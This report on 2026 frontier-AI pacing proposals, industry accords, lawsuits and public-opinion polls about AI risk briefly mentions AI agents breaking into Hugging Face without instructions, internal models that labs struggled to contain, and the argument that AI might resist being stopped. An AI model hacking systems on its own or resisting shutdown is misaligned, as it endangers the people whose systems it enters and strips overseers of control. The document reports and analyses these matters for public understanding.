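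Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay would give people time to study a model before companies use it to build the next one. His other legislative proposals include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

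OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which companies could raise as safety methods improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman about how much smarter than people it gets. The proposal is an important change of emphasis for OpenAI, which in 2023 promised to work out how to control superintelligence within four years.

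OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a limit. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with proof that people can still monitor the model. Companies can measure perplexity, but they can learn little from it about how a model will behave. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour at Hugging Face to reinforcement learning, which can greatly change how a model behaves without making it better at predicting text.

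Google and Musk's xAI seem to have done less. Both signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the chip company Nvidia. Each company accepted an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not specify the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports a promise of controls to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. That wording very probably reflects the summer's incidents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

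### China and President Trump

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". At the signing of the accord, he said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Altman answered that an agreement could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

Competition with China is the most serious practical objection to Amodei's plan. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies, but he hopes to delay development by a year or two. If American companies slowed down by that much and Chinese companies did not, the lead would disappear. The plan could therefore start without China, but it could not achieve the full delay unless China took part or fell further behind.

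Trump's argument assumes that the winner of the race will control what it builds. A country that wins with a system it cannot control may be no better off than the loser. The argument therefore works much better if the main danger is that China will use AI against America than if the danger is that neither country can control its AI.

China's first official signals were hostile. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. China had some reason to doubt Amodei's good faith, because he wants to cooperate with it on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help with an event like July's if the agents came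 from one country and the servers were in the other, though it would not slow anyone down.

### The charge of marketing

Many people suspected that the companies were advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had moved. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, before presenting it to the public as responsible behavior. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing.

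The criticism about checking is fair, and it also applies to the waiting period, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. But Tech Trenches accepts that something probably was delayed, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates in future if the company lets them publish their findings. Marketing is a poor explanation for much of the alarm. Coxon gave up his job, and a statement by Anthropic's head of alignment research that the company has no plan seems unlikely to attract customers.

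Others thought the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the military network in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that when rules are made for companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies can write the rules themselves and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

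A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would not affect a video company. The waiting period and the cost of audits would affect a newcomer that caught up with Anthropic, but the leading companies would face both first. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because the Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic's models followed no published standard. A law that lets a regulator extend waiting periods would need clear limits on when it may do so.

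### Critics who wanted more

Some of the harshest critics thought the slowdown was much too small. Olle Häggström, the mathematician who had tried to help get long-term risks into the European guidelines, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop, and after the second essay he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

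Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the levels he fears. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which is not much time to solve alignment. Under the law Amodei proposes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more he hopes for. So Häggström is right about Anthropic's rule, but the proposed law would provide considerably more time. Even these totals are upper limits, because companies could continue their research with older models while they wait.

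In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticized the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far too weak, so the world gets a faster race and inadequate standards. Amodei does have one good example in the evaluator pledge, which Altman copied almost immediately. Neither man has shown that such gains outweigh the extra speed.

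### Two lawsuits and an unusual alliance

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to supply less or improve their products more slowly, because such agreements harm customers. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

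Publicly replying "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement, and Google later released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The suit may still discourage the coordination that Amodei's plan requires. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share safety methods, but an agreement to delay new models would be much riskier without a law allowing it.

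On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their suit relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives therefore face one suit for supporting a slowdown and another for continuing development despite their fears. If courts treat candid warnings as admissions, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will learn less about the risks.

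Fear of AI also brought together political opponents. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both spoke at an assembly in Washington. People on the left and right may want to restrain AI companies for different reasons, such as lost jobs, the power of billionaires or the survival of humanity, but they can still vote for the same law. Bannon's involvement matters more than Sanders' because Trump can easily ignore a senator who opposes him on nearly everything.

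Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

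OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic was right about this, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI had never planned to release.

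## What surveys and newspapers show about public fear

The public was already worried about AI before the warnings of September 2026. Nobody knows exactly when the worry began, because regular polling on the subject is recent. Newspapers provide a longer record, and *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) traces this worry through three decades of The New York Times. Eric Horvitz had also commissioned the AAAI panel in 2008.

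### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz started with more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They worked with paragraphs because whole articles take too long to label, and a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it".

Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each paragraph. They rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet from the *Terminator* films as an example. An article counted as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did.

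For each year, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of articles about losing control by the number of articles about AI. A simple count would have risen anyway, because the newspaper wrote far more about AI after 2009. The share had more than tripled since the 1980s. Even as this share grew, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period.

The evidence for the tripling is thin. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few film reviews could noticeably change the figure for a quiet year. A paragraph counted if even one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that 19% of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed the mistakes but also excluded 41% of the relevant paragraphs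 that the one-worker rule had caught. If 19% of the mentions of losing control were also mistakes, about 44 of the 231 were wrong. Such errors would not create a rising trend unless they became more common over time, but they make small numbers even less reliable.

As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large online forum, where they found a similar rise. This makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper, although the program had learned from the same labels and Reddit's users are not representative of the public. The study's examples of the fear include the 2009 front-page story about Horvitz's panel, although the panel had wanted to calm people down.

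Ethical concern about AI also rose, and Fast and Horvitz attribute part of the rise to similar existential worries. They cite a 2015 article in which Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about machines that make decisions but have no morality. This is some evidence that fear of losing control led journalists to write more about ethics, but only in the narrow sense of machines that lack ethical reasoning. The study's list of seven concerns didn't include discrimination or privacy, so the study doesn't show whether the fear brought more or less attention to biased software.

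### Five polls in one month

Five national polls of American adults came out within a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Politico's was first, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports most of its results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the last poll, by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

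The table gives one central question from each, in shortened wording.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Will AI act on its own to harm people? Will people use it to harm others? | Most worry about the first, and even more about the second |
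| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, online and by phone | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too quickly 64%, about right 25%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |

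In the headlines, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. Both figures include people who chose the middle answers. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everybody could sensibly be "somewhat concerned", since 1% is a lot for such an outcome. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. These stronger answers give a better estimate of how many people are seriously afraid, and the number is still remarkable.

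### "Concerned", "likely" and "most worried"

Fewer people are afraid when pollsters ask what is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The poll came before the summer's break-in, so some of the difference from September may be a real change in opinion.

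Older polls show the effect of wording more clearly because they were taken closer together. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That statement is easy to agree with because it only says the threat is possible. That year, YouGov twice asked how concerned people were that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and fewer than half were very or somewhat concerned.

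The choice of answers also affects survey results. In August 2025, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about AI dominating humans. The survey offered three levels of concern but only one answer for people who weren't concerned, "not at all". Someone who had barely thought about the issue would probably have picked "somewhat concerned", as 28% of respondents did. In a review of this research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question.

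When people compare dangers, AI acting alone rarely comes first. Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The poll took place two months after agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's instructions. Civiqs (2025) asked Americans to explain in their own words why they considered AI unsafe. They mostly mentioned false output, malicious use and weak regulation, and a machine revolt was a lesser theme. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did, and in August 2025 YouGov (2025) found that nuclear war topped a similar list.

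Yet about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. This is consistent with the greater fear of misuse, because people want human control for reasons unrelated to a machine revolt. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. 81% wanted both the AI and a human involved, and only 3% wanted the AI alone. The same ordinary demand for human oversight led to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. AP-NORC's figure therefore shows strong support for oversight, but it is weak evidence of how many people fear that AI will escape it.

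### Slowing down or stopping

Support for stopping AI development ranges from very few people to about half, depending on the options a poll offers. In Politico's two-option poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. People who wanted slower progress had no obvious answer. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A politician who cites Politico's 48% as support for a long halt would be going further than most of the people polled.

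Most people in the CBS poll thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted to slow down. When a Reuters poll made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Many people seem to want both safety and a lead over other countries, but Dario Amodei's plan and President Trump's objection to it are about what to do when those goals conflict.

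Americans are more likely to think that AI leaders' warnings are sincere than to trust the leaders themselves. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, and only 3% had a lot. These findings are compatible, since people can believe that AI leaders sincerely fear what they are building and still not want them in charge of it.

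### Whether the summer changed opinion

Few survey questions were asked both before and after July 2026. One was whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% of Americans expected more harm in March 2026, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September the share was 53%. So pessimism about daily life grew well before the summer's incidents and did not grow after them. That isn't very surprising, since the break-in at Hugging Face did not affect most people's lives.

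Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the break-in before August, so this comparison can only capture the effect of later news.

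The share of people who think AI is developing too quickly has not risen steadily either. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% held this view in a Fox News poll in January. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% after the summer. These pollsters used different samples and wording, so the drop from 71% to 64% is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

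YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction itself, asking Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, within two weeks of the date on the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), although AI had become much more capable. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise between March and June 2025. This pattern suggests that the fear follows the news at least as much as the technology.

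In March 2026 YouGov asked more broadly whether people were concerned that any technology might end the human race, and 41% were. Anyone who fears this from AI ought to fear it from technology in general, so concern about AI before the summer was probably not much higher than in 2023.

Fear appears to have risen since then, mainly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September, against 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. AP-NORC found a similar partisan gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too quickly.

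The gap between Democrats and Republicans opened before Trump rejected a slowdown in September. In the March poll about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans feared the end of the human race. In August 2023, the two parties had given nearly the same answers when asked whether AI could threaten humanity. They still agree on some questions, and AP-NORC found similar support in both parties for keeping AI under human control.

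Other surveys were taken too early or too rarely to test the effect of the summer's events. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a few weeks before the break-in became public. In Gallup (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose again to 39%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but two readings so far apart cannot show when the increase began.

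Overall, Americans have become more pessimistic about AI since about 2024, but the incidents of 2026 have so far added less to that pessimism than one might expect.

### Other countries

Politico's pollsters asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. According to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55% and 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. Americans were near the top of the range on risk, at about 63%, and 17% of them gave the most extreme answer, that destruction is almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

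In Britain, YouGov found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though again only 29% were very concerned. In a survey by King's College London, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. When the Office for National Statistics asked about harm to people's own lives, 81% mentioned difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% cybercrime (ONS, 2026). These are present harms and misuse, which critics of the 2023 letters feared the public would forget.

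Hardly any pollsters use the words "loss of control", but one in Russia came close. From 3 to 6 November 2026, Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether the fear that AI could escape human control was justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fear definitely justified and 41% rather justified. This adds up to 59%, although the newspaper wrote "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fear exaggerated. Among those over 60, 68% called it justified, compared with 49% of those under 30.

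Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Western countries, but their review concentrates on North America and Europe, and they warn against generalising from it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. These findings are about AI in general. A person can expect AI to make their country richer and also think that a sufficiently advanced system might escape control, as many AI researchers do. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The evidence therefore shows that enthusiasm is more common in China and India, but not that fear of losing control is rare there.

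### How people form these views

In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal tested how Britons react to eight common stories about AI. Four were hopeful, such as AI extending people's lives, and four were fearful, such as AI rising up against people. Only the stories that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which fits the idea that films shaped what they pictured. But the survey recorded reactions to the stories and could not show that the stories had caused the fear. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence of cause, and in them five headlines about extinction raised people's concern only slightly.

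Cave and his colleagues also found that respondents felt they had no control over how AI develops. Some cited the power of companies or governments, and others thought technology simply takes its course. That is loss of control to other people rather than to AI. This feeling may help explain why Americans worry more about people using AI than about AI agents, and why so few trust the companies' leaders.

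In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and discussed the topics with 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: whether developers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as they scale it up, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down.

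The debate over whether chatbots have minds probably matters most for fear of losing control. Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool will ask who controls it, while someone who sees it as a mind will ask what it wants. The study does not test this, though, and its interviewees were professionals, so it offers only indirect evidence about the general public's fears.

In a study by Clearer Thinking, a statistical model based on age, sex and similar traits accounted for only 8% of the differences in how concerned people were. Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people less afraid. In a late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared the end of the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. The respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who reads a lot about the dangers of AI may well feel knowledgeable.

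Many people also lack a consistent view of AI. Android Central (2025) describes a poll by Yahoo and YouGov in which most Americans thought that AI would destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". The two answers are compatible, since a fairly stupid system could start a nuclear war, but probably few respondents had this in mind.

### What AI researchers expect

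*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023. The survey received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. Different groups answered different versions of the question about extinction. One group estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another estimated the probability that this will happen because people are *unable to control* AI, and the median was 10%.

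The median estimates of 5% for extinction from AI by any route and 10% for extinction through loss of control cannot both be right, because the first includes the second. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made extinction easier to imagine. Professional training therefore does not protect people from the framing effects found in public polls, and both medians are rough impressions rather than calculations. Researchers who worry about the subject may also have been more willing to answer.

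The newer survey by Field, with 111 responses, is too small to update these numbers, but it helps explain the disagreement. The experts who responded fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This split closely resembles the debate about minds that Anthis and colleagues describe. Field also found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for thinking that AI systems might resist being stopped.

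The 27% of American voters who call extinction likely can't be compared directly with the typical researcher's estimate of 5% or 10%, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. The two figures therefore don't show that the public is more frightened than the experts. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might well call the risk "significant" in Politico's poll. The researchers' estimates do suggest, however, that relatively few of them would join the 17% who consider destruction almost certain.

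### Votes and laws

People who think AI may end humanity rarely base their vote on it. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among the 27% who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. Some may have answered the extinction question without much thought. Others may believe it but see no way for their vote to help. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A voter who fears AI has little reason to switch parties if both seem equally useless.

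The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections is poor evidence that fear of AI changed votes, because people can disapprove of a policy without basing their vote on it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 31% approved of Trump's policy on AI, and that even among his own voters 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue.

Local and economic worries seem to matter more in elections. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Birnbaum calls such construction one of the most potent AI issues of the midterms. RealClearPolling describes another poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Chapman University's annual fear survey found similar worries. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη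 μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI entered the survey's top ten fears for the first time in 2026, with 52% fearing that it could harm politics and 50% that it could harm the economy. The researchers had not asked specifically about AI before, so the result does not show that these fears had grown.

The AI industry evidently thinks elections matter. Birnbaum reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

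Most Americans have wanted more regulation of AI for some time. In early 2026, before the break-in, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Yet The Straits Times reported that federal lawmakers had done little. The accord that Trump signed with the companies nine days after the Reuters poll ended has no legal force. It may have been partly a response to public worry, but nobody involved has given that as the reason.

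California and New York passed their laws on frontier models before the alarm of 2026, and both states weakened them despite public support for regulation. With 86% in favour and only 6% treating AI as a top issue, a legislator risks little by voting for safety standards, but also loses few votes by letting a bill die. Companies that would have to pay for the standards care a great deal about the outcome and can put more pressure on that legislator than voters who agree with the bill but care more about other issues.
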